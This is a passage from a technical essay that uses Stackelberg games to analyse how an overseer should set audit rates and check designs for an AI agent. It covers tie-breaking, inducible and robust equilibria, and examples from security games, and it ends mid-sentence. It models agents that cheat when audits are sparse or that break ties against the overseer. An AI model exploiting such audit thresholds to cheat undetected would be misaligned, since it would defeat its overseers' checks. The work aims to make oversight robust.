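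The same tie arises when both parties move at once. The overseer again audits with probability 1/10, which leaves the agent indifferent, but in this equilibrium the agent cheats one time in five. It must cheat just often enough to make the overseer indifferent between auditing and not auditing, since otherwise the overseer would not randomize. If the overseer commits first, the agent must not cheat at all, since otherwise the overseer would have no best rate. The agent has the same incentives in both games, and its behaviour differs only because the requirement on the overseer differs. In each case, the equilibrium requires the tied agent to do whatever makes the overseer's choice optimal.

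An overseer therefore can't rely on the argument to justify auditing exactly 10 percent of the work. The proof assumes that the overseer is choosing optimally against the agent's plan, and from this it follows that the agent plans to comply. An overseer that doesn't know the plan can't assume this. If it audits 10 percent of the work and the agent cheats, the agent has made no mistake by its own payoffs. The overseer was wrong about the plan, and the two were never in equilibrium. Lipnowski and colleagues similarly consider the favourable assumption harmless for calculating the highest payoff the leader could get, but they think using it for prediction or design amounts to selecting the leader's favourite equilibrium.

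Laboratory evidence on the ultimatum game is another reason not to treat equilibrium as a forecast. In a 2004 meta-analysis of 37 papers with 75 experimental results, Oosterbeek, Sloof and Van De Kuilen found that proposers offered 40 percent of the money on average and that responders rejected 16 percent of offers, with fewer rejections when the share was larger. A responder who rejects a positive offer gives up money, so these results are not direct evidence about ties. They suggest that people's payoffs included something besides the money, such as a dislike of unfair treatment. This still matters for the equilibrium argument, which depends on the responder accepting any offer above zero. In the audit game, the argument likewise depends on a preference of a hundredth of a unit being enough to determine what the agent does.

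### The argument from small adjustments

The other argument for optimism is about the overseer's payoff, not how the agent behaves at a tie. Let $H$ be the overseer's best payoff under the optimistic assumption and $L$ the supremum under the pessimistic one.

*Leadership games with convex strategy sets* (von Stengel and Zamir, 2010) shows that, in games with finitely many actions and randomized designs, the overseer's payoffs in subgame perfect equilibrium form the interval $[L,H]$. $L$ is the minimum because an overseer receiving less could switch to a design that guarantees it almost $L$ however the agent breaks ties, and $H$ is the maximum because it assumes the most favourable choice at every tie. The paper also shows that these payoffs, compared as a set, are at least as high as the overseer's equilibrium payoffs when both parties move at the same time.

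If $L$ is below $H$, some equilibria involve unfavourable choices. Lipnowski and colleagues show how this works in persuasion games, in which a sender commits to a rule for what information a receiver will see. Their proof, which builds on earlier work by Wu, supports a low payoff for the sender by having the receiver break ties against the sender after any rule other than the equilibrium one, so the sender gains nothing by switching. If $L=H$, the receiver favours the sender in every tie that actually arises, in every equilibrium. The equilibrium argument for assuming favourable ties therefore depends on $L$ being equal to $H$.

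The equality $L=H$ holds if no action is weakly dominated by, or payoff-equivalent to, another action or a random mixture of others. One action weakly dominates another if it is at least as good for the agent whatever the overseer does, and better in at least one case. Two actions are payoff-equivalent if they give the agent the same payoff whatever the overseer does. The condition depends only on the agent's payoffs, and it ensures that every action is inducible, meaning that some design makes it the agent's only best response.

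To see why this is enough, let $x^*$ be the best optimistic design and $y^*$ the response that gives the overseer $H$. Let $z$ be a design under which $y^*$ is the only best response. The overseer can then commit to a mixture that uses $x^*$ with probability $1-\varepsilon$ and $z$ with probability $\varepsilon$. Call this mixture $x_\varepsilon$. For any other action $y$, the agent's preference for $y^*$ is

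$$(1-\varepsilon)\,[u_A(x^*,y^*)-u_A(x^*,y)]+\varepsilon\,[u_A(z,y^*)-u_A(z,y)].$$

The bracket for $x^*$ is at least zero, because $y^*$ is a best response there, and the bracket for $z$ is positive. The agent therefore strictly prefers $y^*$ under the mixture, and the tie has gone. The overseer's payoff is

$$(1-\varepsilon)H+\varepsilon\,u_O(z,y^*),$$

which approaches $H$ as $\varepsilon$ shrinks. Since the agent has only one best response to each of these designs, the pessimistic overseer gets the same payoffs from them, so $L$ is at least $H$. It can't be higher, so the two are equal.

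In the audit game, $z$ is to audit every task. Mixing it into the 10 percent rule with probability $\varepsilon$ raises the audit rate to $0.1+0.9\varepsilon$ and changes the overseer's payoff to $-0.1-0.9\varepsilon$. An audit rate of 10.1 percent corresponds to $\varepsilon=1/900$, which means the overseer keeps the rule it computed under the optimistic assumption but audits with certainty on one task in 900, chosen at random.

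Almost all payoffs satisfy a slightly weaker condition that is still sufficient. It depends on the largest margin by which any design can make the agent prefer a given action to all others. In the audit game, this margin is 9 for complying (when the overseer always audits) and 1 for cheating (when it never does). An action with a positive margin is inducible. An action with a negative margin is never a best response, so the overseer can ignore it. Only a margin of exactly zero is a problem, because the agent may then take the action at a tie but never strictly prefers it. Raising all the agent's payoffs from an action by some amount raises its margin by the same amount, so random payoffs produce a margin of exactly zero with probability zero.

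Coincidences do occur in models people write down. Lipnowski and colleagues describe a judge who may acquit a defendant, sentence the defendant to life in prison or impose the death penalty. The judge wants to convict only the guilty and regards the two sentences as equivalent. A prosecutor decides what evidence to produce and gets 1 from a life sentence, 0 from an acquittal and −1 from a death sentence. The defendant is initially 25 percent likely to be guilty. If the judge breaks ties in the prosecutor's favour, the prosecutor's best plan leaves the judge certain of innocence half the time and 50 percent sure of guilt the other half, for an expected payoff of 0.5. If the judge breaks ties the other way, the same plan gives the prosecutor −0.5, which is worse than the 0 from producing no evidence. The prosecutor can't remove the tie by adjusting the plan, because no evidence can make this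 judge prefer one sentence to the other.

Such cases are exceptional in persuasion as well. Lipnowski and colleagues prove that, with finitely many actions and states, the sender's equilibrium payoff is unique for almost all receiver payoffs, whatever the sender's preferences and the receiver's initial beliefs. They also consider the argument that a leader with the power to commit should be able to steer the follower towards the leader's favourite equilibrium. This defence of optimism is less convincing if the commitment is doubtful, so they add a small probability that the sender can secretly choose the message itself, in a finite model where the sender cares only about the receiver's action. As this probability shrinks to zero, the sender's lowest equilibrium payoff converges to $L$. If $L=H$, the sender therefore gets close to its full payoff in every equilibrium, even with slightly imperfect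 commitment and no power to steer.

### Equal values and fragile designs

When $L$ and $H$ are equal, the optimistic design can look safer than it is. By a theorem of Bulinski and colleagues, a randomized best design is almost always unstable even in that case. In the audit game, $L$ and $H$ are both −0.1, but the overseer's payoff at the optimistic design can be as low as −9.6.

These facts are compatible because they concern different designs. The optimistic overseer gets $H$ at $x^*$, while the pessimistic overseer approaches $H$ through the mixtures $x_\varepsilon$, none of which is $x^*$. The proof that $L=H$ does not limit how much the overseer can lose at $x^*$ if the tied agent chooses badly. An overseer may therefore use the optimistic calculation to estimate what oversight can achieve, but it should implement one of the mixtures. Bulinski and colleagues add that a mixture too close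 to $x^*$ is still dangerous, since an agent that accepts small losses may choose the harmful response. At an audit rate of 10.1 percent, for example, cheating leaves the agent only 0.01 worse off.

They illustrate their theorem with a game in which each party has two actions and the agent earns 1 if its action matches the overseer's and 0 if it doesn't. The agent is tied when the overseer plays each action half the time. Let the overseer's payoffs be $a$ if both choose their first action, $d$ if both choose their second, $b$ if only the overseer chooses its first, and $c$ if only the agent does. The agent's two responses at the tie give the overseer

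$$\frac{a+c}{2}\quad\text{and}\quad\frac{b+d}{2}.$$

Randomizing is best for the overseer if the larger of these exceeds both $a$ and $d$, the payoffs from its two pure designs. If all four payoffs are independent draws from the same uniform distribution, this happens with probability 19/48. So about 40 percent of optimistic solutions in this game are unstable, and the rest are pure designs with no tie.

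The example also explains the bound on small losses. Suppose the payoffs are uniform between $-W$ and $W$. The loss from an unfavourable choice at the tie is at most $\Delta$ if $a+c$ and $b+d$ differ by at most $2\Delta$. Once three of the payoffs are fixed, the fourth must fall within a range of width $4\Delta$, out of a total width of $2W$, which has probability at most $2\Delta/W$. For payoffs between −10 and 10, the best design is therefore randomized with a loss of 0.1 or less at most 2 percent of the time.

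The general proof repeats this calculation for every design that could be optimal and every pair of responses that could be tied there, and adds up the probabilities. This gives the bound of a constant times $\Delta/W$. But the number of candidate designs can grow very fast with the number of actions, so in a large game the bound is informative only for losses that are tiny compared with $W$.

The two results need different assumptions, which matters when the agent earns 1 for a pass and 0 for a fail. The pure-or-unstable theorem still applies, because it holds for any fixed agent payoffs as long as the overseer's are random. The equality of $L$ and $H$ may not hold, because these rewards make some of the agent's payoffs exactly equal.

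Bulinski and colleagues study a family of games in which this happens. In one member of the family, an overseer chooses between a strict and a lenient check, and an agent chooses between a routine and an ambitious method. The routine method scores 1 under either check. The ambitious method scores 0 under the strict check and 2 under the lenient one. The overseer's payoffs are as follows:

| | Routine method | Ambitious method |
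|---|---|---|
| Strict check | 0 | 4 |
| Lenient check | 1 | 2 |

If the agent's reward is its score, the agent is indifferent when the two checks are equally likely. The overseer can use the strict check slightly less than half the time and get a payoff of almost 3, so $L=H=3$. If the agent instead gets a pass for any score of 1 or more, the routine method always passes and the ambitious one passes only under the lenient check. Any chance of a strict check now makes the agent prefer the routine method. The overseer's best design is always to use the lenient check, which is worth 2 if the indifferent agent chooses the ambitious method and 1 if it doesn't. No small adjustment would make the agent prefer the ambitious method, so the overseer's payoff depends on how the agent breaks the tie.

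## Overseers who cannot remove the tie

Under the pass-or-fail reward, the agent was willing to use the ambitious method, but no design could make it prefer that method. Von Stengel and Zamir identify two situations in which even an overseer that can randomize freely has this problem. Either another action weakly dominates the one the overseer wants, or another action always gives the agent the same payoff. Guo and colleagues add a more practical cause, that the overseer's own options may be too inflexible for the adjustment it needs.

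### Dominated and equivalent actions

In von Stengel and Zamir's example of a dominated action, the overseer chooses a row, the agent chooses a column, and each cell lists the overseer's payoff first.

| | Left | Right |
|---|---|---|
| Top | 9, 9 | 0, 9 |
| Bottom | 5, 6 | 5, 7 |

The overseer wants the agent to answer Top with Left. If the overseer plays Top with probability $p$, Left gives the agent $6+3p$ and Right gives it $7+2p$. Right is better by $1-p$, so the agent strictly prefers Right unless $p = 1$, when it is indifferent. When the agent chooses Right, the overseer gets $5(1-p)$.

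An optimistic overseer always plays Top and expects 9, while a pessimistic one always plays Bottom and gets 5. Any payoff above 5 therefore depends on the agent breaking the tie in the overseer's favour. The small step that worked in the audit game does harm here, because if the overseer plays Bottom one time in a hundred, the agent switches to Right for certain and the overseer's payoff falls to 0.05.

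The choice between Top and Bottom depends on how the agent breaks ties, which its payoffs don't determine. If a tied agent picks Left with probability $g$, Top is worth $9g$ to the overseer, which beats Bottom's 5 only if $g$ is above 5/9. An overseer that can observe the agent's choice and pay for it can easily remove the tie by offering a bonus of 0.01 for Left. The agent then strictly prefers Left under Top, and the overseer keeps 8.99.

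Payoff-equivalent actions are harder to deal with because the agent is tied under every design. Suppose the payoffs are these:

| | Left | Right |
|---|---|---|
| Top | 8, 3 | 0, 3 |
| Bottom | 2, 1 | 6, 1 |

The optimistic overseer plays Top expecting 8 but may get 0. A cautious overseer assumes the worse of the two columns for any probability $p$ of playing Top. Left gives it $2+6p$ and Right gives it $6-6p$, and the smaller of these is highest at $p=1/3$, where both equal 4. It would choose the same $p$ against an opponent that wanted to hurt it, even though this agent is indifferent between the columns. Von Stengel and Zamir calculate the pessimistic value $L$ in the same way, by counting the worst action in each group of equivalent ones. An AI system is in the agent's position if two behaviours earn it the same reward.

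### A patrol with fixed routes

The favourable assumption is still the standard convention in security games, according to *Continuation-Adjusted Full-Support Indifference in a Feedback Stackelberg Attacker--Defender Attrition Game* (2025). Guo and colleagues report that real systems have used it too, including one for Los Angeles airport and one for the US Federal Air Marshal Service. The usual justification is the argument from small adjustments, but they show that this argument can fail when the defender (the overseer) has to steer the attacker (the agent) with patrols that each cover a fixed set of targets.

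*Inducible Equilibrium for Security Games* (Guo, Gan and colleagues, 2018), a shorter version of the work, sets out the payoffs for an example with four targets. The defender loses nothing if the attacker strikes a guarded target.

| Target | Attacker's payoff, unguarded | Attacker's payoff, guarded | Defender's payoff, unguarded |
|---|---|---|---|
| $t_1$ | 2 | −4 | −1 |
| $t_2$ | 1 | −2 | −0.5 |
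| $t_3$ | 2 | −4 | −2 |
| $t_4$ | 2 | −4 | −2 |

If the defender's single patrol can divide its time freely, the defender can easily break the tie by guarding $t_2$ slightly less and the other targets slightly more. The attacker then goes to $t_2$, where an attack does the least damage. Now suppose the patrol must follow one of four routes. Route A covers $t_1$ and $t_2$, route B covers $t_3$, route C covers $t_4$, and route D covers $t_2$, $t_3$ and $t_4$.

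The best optimistic design uses A, B and C a third of the time each. It guards every target with probability 1/3, so every attack gives the attacker an expected payoff of 0. If the attacker picks $t_2$, the defender's expected payoff is $-0.5\times 2/3=-1/3$.

No design makes the attacker strictly prefer $t_2$. Let $a$, $b$, $c$ and $d$ be the probabilities of the four routes. An attack on $t_2$ pays $1-3(a+d)$ and an attack on $t_1$ pays $2-6a$, so $t_2$ is better than $t_1$ only if

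$$a>\tfrac13+d.$$

The payoff from attacking $t_3$ is $2-6(b+d)$, so $t_2$ is better than $t_3$ only if $6b>1+3(a-d)$. Since $a-d$ is above 1/3, $b$ must also be above 1/3, and so must $c$. But then $a$, $b$ and $c$ are all above 1/3 and add up to more than 1, which is impossible for probabilities. The optimistic design is the only one under which $t_2$ is tied for best.

Near that design, the defender does best by using route A slightly less often. The attacker then strictly prefers $t_1$, and the defender's payoff is just below −2/3, twice the loss in the optimistic calculation. A quite different design does better. Using routes A and D half the time each keeps $t_2$ always guarded and leaves the other three targets tied. Moving one percentage point from A to D then makes the attacker prefer $t_1$ by 0.12 and gives the defender −0.51.

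| Design | Attacker picks the tied target best for the defender | Best payoff the defender can approach nearby | Attacker picks the tied target worst for the defender |
|---|---|---|---|
| A, B and C, a third each | −1/3 | −2/3 | −4/3 |
| A and D, half each | −1/2 | −1/2 | −1 |

The optimistic calculation therefore makes two mistakes in this game. It overstates what the defender will get, and it picks the wrong design.

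### The guarantee of a design

Guo and colleagues call the third column the utility guarantee. It is the best payoff the overseer can approach with designs arbitrarily close to $x$, even if the agent breaks every tie against it:

$$G(x)=\limsup_{x'\to x}\ \min_{y\in BR(x')}u_O(x',y).$$

With a small adjustment, the overseer can secure only inducible actions, so the guarantee is the overseer's payoff from the most favourable inducible action among the best responses at $x$. Guo and colleagues treat payoff-equivalent actions as one action and count the worst of them.

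An inducible Stackelberg equilibrium is a design with the highest guarantee, together with the response that yields it. In the four-target game, the design is to use routes A and D half the time each, and the response is an attack on $t_1$. In the audit game, the equilibrium is the 10 percent rate with compliance, which is also the optimistic solution.

Such an equilibrium always exists, even when there is no best pessimistic design. For each inducible action, the designs under which it is a best response form a closed and bounded set, and the overseer's payoff from that action is continuous, so the payoff has a maximum on that set. The largest of these finitely many maxima is the highest guarantee, which equals $L$. At least one action (or group of equivalent actions) must be inducible, because any two non-equivalent actions tie only on a thin slice of the set of designs, and finitely many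 thin slices can't fill that set.

The definition handles the lack of an optimum by assigning a design the payoff that nearby designs achieve. The overseer therefore shouldn't use the equilibrium design unchanged. With routes A and D at exactly half each, the defender gets −1 if the attacker picks $t_3$. The defender still has to move away from the tie, but it now knows that there is a safe way to do so and roughly what payoff to expect.

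The best design can guarantee arbitrarily many times as much as the optimistic design. Guo and colleagues construct a family of games with $n$ targets and one patrol in which the optimistic design guarantees $1/(n-1)$ and the best design guarantees $1/2$.

### Permission to skip a target

The two solutions agree if any part of a schedule is also a schedule, a condition that Guo and colleagues take from earlier work. For example, if a patrol may visit three targets, it may also visit any one or two of them. Suppose that in the optimistic solution the attacker strikes a target $t^*$ that the defender guards some of the time. The defender can skip $t^*$ on a few of the patrols that include it and visit the other targets as before. This lowers protection only at $t^*$, so the attacker strictly prefers $t^*$.

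The proof works only if the defender guards $t^*$ at least occasionally, since otherwise there is no protection to remove. For example, an attack on $t^*$ might be worth 1 to the attacker when $t^*$ is never guarded, while an attack on the only other target is worth 1 even when that target is always guarded. The defender can't reduce protection at $t^*$ or increase it at the other target, so the tie remains.

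In the four-target game, letting the patrol skip a target helps the defender more than removing a tie. Suppose the patrol on route A may skip $t_2$. The best design uses route D with probability 1/2, the full route A with probability 1/6 and route A without $t_2$ with probability 1/3. It guards $t_2$ with probability 2/3 and each of the other targets with probability 1/2, and the attacker's expected payoff is −1 whichever target it attacks. An attack on $t_2$ now reduces the defender's expected payoff by only 1/6, and the defender can make the attacker prefer that target by skipping it slightly more often. With the same single patrol, the payoff the defender can secure rises from almost −1/2 to almost −1/6.

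The same condition helps a defender that is unsure whether the attacker has observed its design. *Stackelberg vs. Nash in Security Games* (2014) proves that, under this kind of condition, any optimal commitment is also an equilibrium strategy when both parties move at the same time. In its experiments, this remained true in most games that violated the condition, but not when the attacker could strike several targets.

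Many real patrols don't meet the condition. Guo and colleagues give the example of air marshals assigned to a chain of connecting flights, who cannot skip one. Another example is a guard who protects everything within a certain radius, whether or not the defender wants it protected.

### How often it happens in random games

To see whether such cases are rare, Guo and colleagues generated random security games. They drew whole-number rewards from 0 to 5 and penalties from −5 to 0. Each route covered a fixed number of randomly chosen targets, and every target lay on at least one route.

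In games with 100 targets and one patrol, between 15 and 30 percent of the targets were inducible, with higher shares when there were more routes or longer ones. The problem is smaller than these figures suggest, because targets that are never a best response also count as not inducible, and the defender can ignore them. Only targets that can be tied for best but never strictly best cause trouble.

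A more direct test covered ten settings with 50 games each. Guo and colleagues call an optimistic design overoptimistic if its promised value is higher than its guaranteed value, and suboptimal if another design has a higher guaranteed value.

| Targets | Settings | Patrols | Overoptimistic | Suboptimal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 400 | 4 | 3 or 5 | 18–26% | 6–14% |
| 600 | 3 | 3 | 24–38% | 4–10% |
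| 800 | 3 | 3 | 24–26% | 6–10% |

Across all 500 games, 127 optimistic designs were overoptimistic, and 38 of those were also suboptimal. A suboptimal design is always overoptimistic, so in the other 89 cases the design had the best guarantee available and only the promised payoff was too high. The differences between settings mean little, since each setting had 50 games and 4 percent of 50 is two games.

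These results show that ties of this kind also occur outside hand-built examples. They are much weaker evidence of how often an overseer will meet one, because whole-number payoffs produce many exact coincidences. In the setting with the highest rate of overoptimism, 18 routes of 38 targets each have 684 places for 600 targets, so at least 516 targets lie on exactly one route. That is an average of nearly 29 per route, and those on the same route are all guarded with the same probability. Only 36 pairs of attacker payoffs are available to distinguish them, so many targets must look identical to the attacker.

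If the payoffs were drawn from a continuous distribution, the rate would be zero, because a margin of exactly zero would have probability zero. But this helps little if the overseer has to estimate the payoffs. If both of the attacker's payoffs at $t_2$ in the fixed-route game are 0.01 higher, the defender's value is about −0.33 under either assumption about ties. If they are 0.01 lower, it is −0.5 under either assumption. Neither version has a tie that the defender cannot break, but a defender that doesn't know the attacker's payoffs to within 0.01 can't tell which value applies. Even in the better version, the attacker never prefers $t_2$ by more than 0.01.

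Random games also tend to be too easy for the overseer. Krever, Černý and colleagues (2025), in *GUARD*, analyse games in which all payoffs are independent and uniform between 0 and 1. If the overseer has $n$ actions, its payoff from the agent's reply to each one is another random draw, and the best of these $n$ draws averages $n/(n+1)$. With 99 actions, the best fixed action yields 0.99 on average and involves no tie, so randomizing can add at most 0.01 on average. They find a similar result for random security games in which the schedules divide up the targets without overlap. Given enough schedules, a single patrol that goes out only a small fraction of the time reduces the defender's expected loss to the order of $1/\sqrt{T}$ for $T$ targets.

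Krever and colleagues built test games from real data, including GPS tracks of elephants in Cameroon and maps of infrastructure in New York. Measuring inducibility in games like these would better show how common the problem is in practice, though the results would still depend on how finely the modeller distinguishes the payoffs.

### Agents and overseers averse to risk

So far, both parties have cared only about expected payoffs. Such an agent always has a single action at least as good as any random mixture of actions, so we need only ask which single actions the overseer can induce. *Stackelberg Games with Convex Risk Measures* (Sinha, 2026) drops this assumption. In its model, both parties choose before they know the conditions in the environment, and each gives extra weight to bad outcomes. An agent may then strictly prefer a mixture, because mixing hedges against the unknown conditions.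 Sinha counts a response as inducible if it is the agent's only best response, or if the overseer can get arbitrarily close to it with unique best responses to nearby designs.

Inducibility can fail badly here. In one of Sinha's examples there are two equally likely conditions, and both parties judge a design by the worse of the two. The agent has two methods. The overseer gets 1 if the agent uses method $a$ in the first condition or method $b$ in the second, and 0 otherwise. If the agent uses $a$ with probability $q$, the overseer's value is the smaller of $q$ and $1-q$, so it wants an even mixture. If the overseer plays its own first action with probability $p$, the agent's value is

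$$\tfrac12-\tfrac p4+q\left(\tfrac p2-\tfrac38\right).$$

The agent uses only $b$ when $p$ is below 3/4 and only $a$ when $p$ is above it. At exactly 3/4 every mixture is equally good for the agent, so the overseer cannot make it choose the mixture that the overseer needs. The optimistic overseer still chooses $p=3/4$, expecting 1/2, because every other design gives it 0.

In another example the agent faces no risk. In both conditions it gets 1 for matching the overseer's action and 0 otherwise, so it is indifferent when the overseer plays each action half the time. The overseer again wants an even mixture of the agent's two methods. The overseer's value is 0.5 with that mixture but about 0.38 if the agent settles on one method, so its own aversion to risk is enough to make the tie matter. (The 0.38 figure uses entropic utility, $-\frac1\theta\log \mathbb{E}[e^{-\theta X}]$ for a random reward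 $X$, with $\theta=1$. A larger $\theta$ means more aversion to risk.)

Sinha proves that two assumptions together restore inducibility. First, the agent must gain strictly from hedging. If two random rewards differ by more than a constant, a blend of them must be worth more to the agent than the same blend of their separate values. Two responses with different random rewards then can't both be best, since the agent would do better by mixing them. Second, roughly, no two different mixtures of the actions the agent might use in a best response can give it the same reward in every condition, which excludes the matching example.

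When both conditions hold, the agent has exactly one best response to every design, and that response changes continuously with the design. A best design therefore exists and is the same under the optimistic and pessimistic assumptions. Entropic utility always meets the hedging condition. Measures under which doubling a reward doubles its value, such as the worst-case rule, do not meet it, because blending a reward with a multiple of itself brings no gain.

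Hedging can even give the overseer finer control. In another of Sinha's examples, with entropic utility, the agent's only best response is to use its first method exactly as often as the overseer plays its first action, so the overseer can get an even mixture from the agent by playing an even mixture itself. In tests based on the elephant data, Sinha found that more risk-averse attackers spread their attacks over more targets.

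The conditions are sufficient but not necessary. The tie in the ordinary audit game violates the second condition because the game has no uncertain environment, but a slightly higher audit rate still removes it. Sinha's model also averages over the overseer's randomization, so it leaves out an agent's aversion to the audit lottery. In the audit game, that aversion only moves the tie. An agent that applies entropic utility with $\theta=0.1$ to the chance of being caught is indifferent at an audit rate of 6.1 percent instead of 10 percent.

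### Audits that cover tasks in bundles

Overseers of an AI system often have to check tasks in fixed bundles. A reviewer who opens a transcript checks every step in it, and a test run exercises many functions at once. The overseer therefore sets one probability of checking for the whole bundle, even if the tasks differ in how tempting misbehaviour is and how much harm it can do.

In another example from Guo and colleagues, the defender loses value because it cannot guard three targets separately. They share one route, which the defender uses with probability $x$, and attacking them gives the attacker payoffs of $1-2x$, $2(1-2x)$ and $3(1-2x)$. Of the three, the attacker prefers the third when $x<1/2$ and the first when $x>1/2$. The middle target is never strictly best, because its payoff is always the average of the other two. The defender values catching an attack there at 100, so the optimistic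 design sets $x=1/2$, which yields 50 if the attacker breaks the tie in the defender's favour but guarantees 0. The best guarantee, about 8.8, comes from a design that steers the attacker to a fourth target on another route. If the patrol could sometimes skip the middle target, so that it was guarded 49 percent of the time, the attacker would strictly prefer that target and the defender would get 49.

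All these attackers have to strike somewhere, whereas an AI system can usually comply instead. In the fixed-route game, using routes A and D half the time each leaves the attacker with −1 or less from any attack, so an attacker that could stay at home and get 0 would prefer that by at least 1. In general, checking all the bundles more often makes every kind of cheating less attractive. An overseer with spare capacity can therefore break a tie between cheating and complying without splitting any bundle.

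An overseer that buys only as much capacity as the optimistic calculation requires has none left over to remove the tie. Suppose there are three bundles, and on each one cheating gives the agent 1 if undetected and −2 if caught, while complying gives 0. Each bundle needs an audit rate of 1/3, so one audit per period appears to be enough. But at that capacity the overseer can't raise the rate for one bundle without lowering it for another, so complying is never the agent's only best response. With 5 percent more capacity, the overseer can audit each bundle 35 percent of the time, and the agent prefers complying by 0.05. Guo and colleagues warn about using optimistic solutions to set capacity, since defenders rely on such models to decide what resources to acquire.

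If the overseer can't deter all cheating, it has to decide where the remaining cheating should happen, which puts it in the same position as the defender with fixed routes. Before relying on a design that directs cheating to the least harmful task, the overseer should check that some available combination of audits makes the agent strictly prefer to cheat on that task. If none does, the overseer can either let reviewers skip that task occasionally or move the task into its own bundle.

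## Designs that also hold for near-ties

With 5 percent more capacity, the overseer of the three bundles could make its agent prefer complying by 0.05. That margin is enough if the agent always takes its best option, however slight the advantage, but too small if the agent sometimes takes a loss of 0.06, either through miscalculation or to hurt the overseer. The overseer therefore has to decide how large a loss to guard against.

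Gan, Han and colleagues (2023), in *Robust Stackelberg Equilibria*, assume that the agent takes whichever action is worst for the overseer among those that give the agent a payoff less than $\delta$ below the best it can get. They leave open why the agent might accept a lower payoff. The overseer may be wrong about the agent's payoffs, or the agent may misjudge the design or fail to find its best response.

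An overseer can use the size of such errors to set $\delta$. If its estimate of each of the agent's payoffs is off by at most $e$, the action that is truly best for the agent will look at most $2e$ worse than the best one by the overseer's estimates. In the audit game, an audit rate of 11 percent failed to deter an agent that gained 1.2 instead of 1 from undetected cheating. The overseer knows exactly what the agent gets from complying, so a margin of 0.2 covers that error. This margin requires an audit rate of 12 percent, at which the agent loses 0.024 on average by cheating.

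The agent's mistakes about the audit rate work the same way. Each percentage point changes the payoff from cheating by 0.1. If the agent learns the rate by watching 100 tasks, its estimate of a true rate of 11 percent will typically be off by about three points, which is equivalent to a loss of 0.3. The overseer would have to audit almost 18 percent of the work for an estimate two standard deviations too low to still be above 10 percent.

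### Why the inequality has to be strict

The set of responses that the overseer guards against is

$$BR_\delta(x)=\{\,y:\ u_A(x,y)>\max_{y'}u_A(x,y')-\delta\,\}.$$

A robust Stackelberg equilibrium is a design that solves

$$\max_x\ \min_{y\in BR_\delta(x)}u_O(x,y),$$

together with the response in that set that is worst for the overseer. Let $R(\delta)$ be the overseer's payoff in this equilibrium.

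The definition leaves out an action that costs the agent exactly $\delta$. In the audit game, this is what gives the overseer a best rate, $(1+\delta)/10$. Gan and colleagues show the difference in a game with three designs. Here it is with $\delta=0.1$ and with labels from oversight, the overseer's payoff first:

| | Agent cheats | Agent complies |
|---|---|---|
| Thorough check | 0, −1 | 0, 0 |
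| Light check | 0, −0.1 | 1, 0 |
| No check | 0, 1 | 0, 0 |

The overseer gains only if it makes a light check and the agent complies. An agent that cheats under a light check loses exactly 0.1. If the overseer must allow for an agent that will cheat even at a loss of exactly 0.1, making a light check every time guarantees it nothing. It does better by making a thorough check with a small probability $\xi$, which raises the agent's loss from cheating above 0.1 and gives the overseer $1-\xi$. A smaller positive $\xi$ is always better, but $\xi=0$ guarantees nothing, so there is no best design. If the overseer only has to allow for cheating at losses below 0.1, it can make a light check every time and get 1.

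With the strict inequality, a best design exists in every game with finitely many actions and randomized designs. Take a sequence of designs that converges to $x^*$ and whose guaranteed payoffs approach the supremum. There are finitely many sets of actions, so we can choose the sequence such that $BR_\delta$ is the same set $S$ throughout. Every action outside $S$ falls short of the agent's best payoff by at least $\delta$ under each design in the sequence, and so also under $x^*$. Therefore no new action joins the set at $x^*$, and the overseer's guaranteed payoff there is at least the supremum. With the inclusive definition, an action outside $S$ falls short by more than $\delta$ along the sequence but may fall short by exactly $\delta$ at $x^*$, where it would join the set.

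The strict inequality guarantees that a best design exists, but that design often lies exactly where the overseer's payoff drops. With $\delta=0.1$, the robust audit rate is 11 percent, which gives the overseer a payoff of −0.11. If the agent will accept a loss of exactly 0.1, it may cheat despite these audits, and the overseer's payoff falls to −9.56. The overseer should therefore set $\delta$ somewhat above the largest loss it expects the agent to accept.

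A robust design doesn't always remove a tie. In another game from Gan and colleagues, here with $\delta=0.2$, the overseer's favourite design leaves the agent indifferent between two actions, which are worth 1 and 0.9 to the overseer. To make the agent prefer the better action by 0.2, the overseer would have to use a different design a fifth of the time. That design is worth nothing to the overseer, so it would get only 0.8. It does better to keep the tie, which gives it 0.9 even if the agent chooses the worse action.

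### The cost of a margin

How much a margin costs depends on how strongly the overseer can steer the agent. The inducibility gap $\Delta$ is the largest margin with which the overseer can make every one of the agent's actions the preferred one, each by some design:

$$\Delta=\min_{y}\ \max_{x}\ \min_{y'\neq y}\,[\,u_A(x,y)-u_A(x,y')\,].$$

(Gan and colleagues define the gap in words in this way, but a formula in their paper reverses the order of the first minimum and the maximum. That formula would require a single design to favour every action at once.)

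Scale both parties' payoffs to lie between 0 and 1, and let $H$ again be the overseer's best payoff under the optimistic assumption. Gan and colleagues prove that

$$H\ \ge\ R(\delta)\ \ge\ H-\frac{\delta}{\Delta}\qquad\text{whenever } 0<\delta<\Delta.$$

The proof uses the same kind of mixture that removes an exact tie, with the weight now set by $\delta$. Let $x^*$ be the best optimistic design and $y^*$ the response it relies on. By the definition of the gap, some design $z$ makes the agent prefer $y^*$ to everything else by at least $\Delta$. The overseer commits to

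$$\hat x=\Bigl(1-\frac{\delta}{\Delta}\Bigr)x^*+\frac{\delta}{\Delta}\,z.$$

Under $x^*$ the agent likes $y^*$ at least as much as any other action, and under $z$ it prefers $y^*$ by at least $\Delta$. Under the mixture it therefore prefers $y^*$ by at least $\frac{\delta}{\Delta}\cdot\Delta=\delta$, so $y^*$ is the only response the overseer has to consider. When the agent plays $y^*$, the overseer gets $H$ from $x^*$ and at least 0 from $z$, so its payoff from the mixture is at least $(1-\delta/\Delta)H$. Since $H$ is at most 1, this is at least $H-\delta/\Delta$.

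In the audit game, the largest available margins are 9 for complying and 1 for cheating, so $\Delta=1$. Both parties' payoffs span a range of 10, so the bound allows a loss of up to $10\delta$ in the game's units, while the actual loss is $\delta/10$.

| $\delta$ | Robust audit rate | Overseer's payoff | Payoff guaranteed by the general bound |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 10.1% | −0.101 | −0.2 |
| 0.1 | 11% | −0.11 | −1.1 |
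| 0.5 | 15% | −0.15 | −5.1 |
| 5 | 60% | −0.6 | none |
| 9 | 100% | −1 | none |

The bound is a hundred times too high here, for two reasons. First, it uses the smallest margin over all actions, including cheating, which the overseer does not want to induce. The margin for compliance is 9, so the mixture needs a weight of only $\delta/9$ on constant audits, which reduces the bound to about $1.1\delta$. Second, the bound assumes that $z$ gives the overseer the lowest payoff in the game, −10. Auditing every task of a compliant agent gives the overseer −1, only 0.9 less than the optimistic −0.1, so the loss is $0.9\times\delta/9=\delta/10$.

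An overseer that knows its own game can do this calculation directly. If $m$ is the margin by which $z$ makes the agent prefer $y^*$, a margin of $\delta$ costs at most

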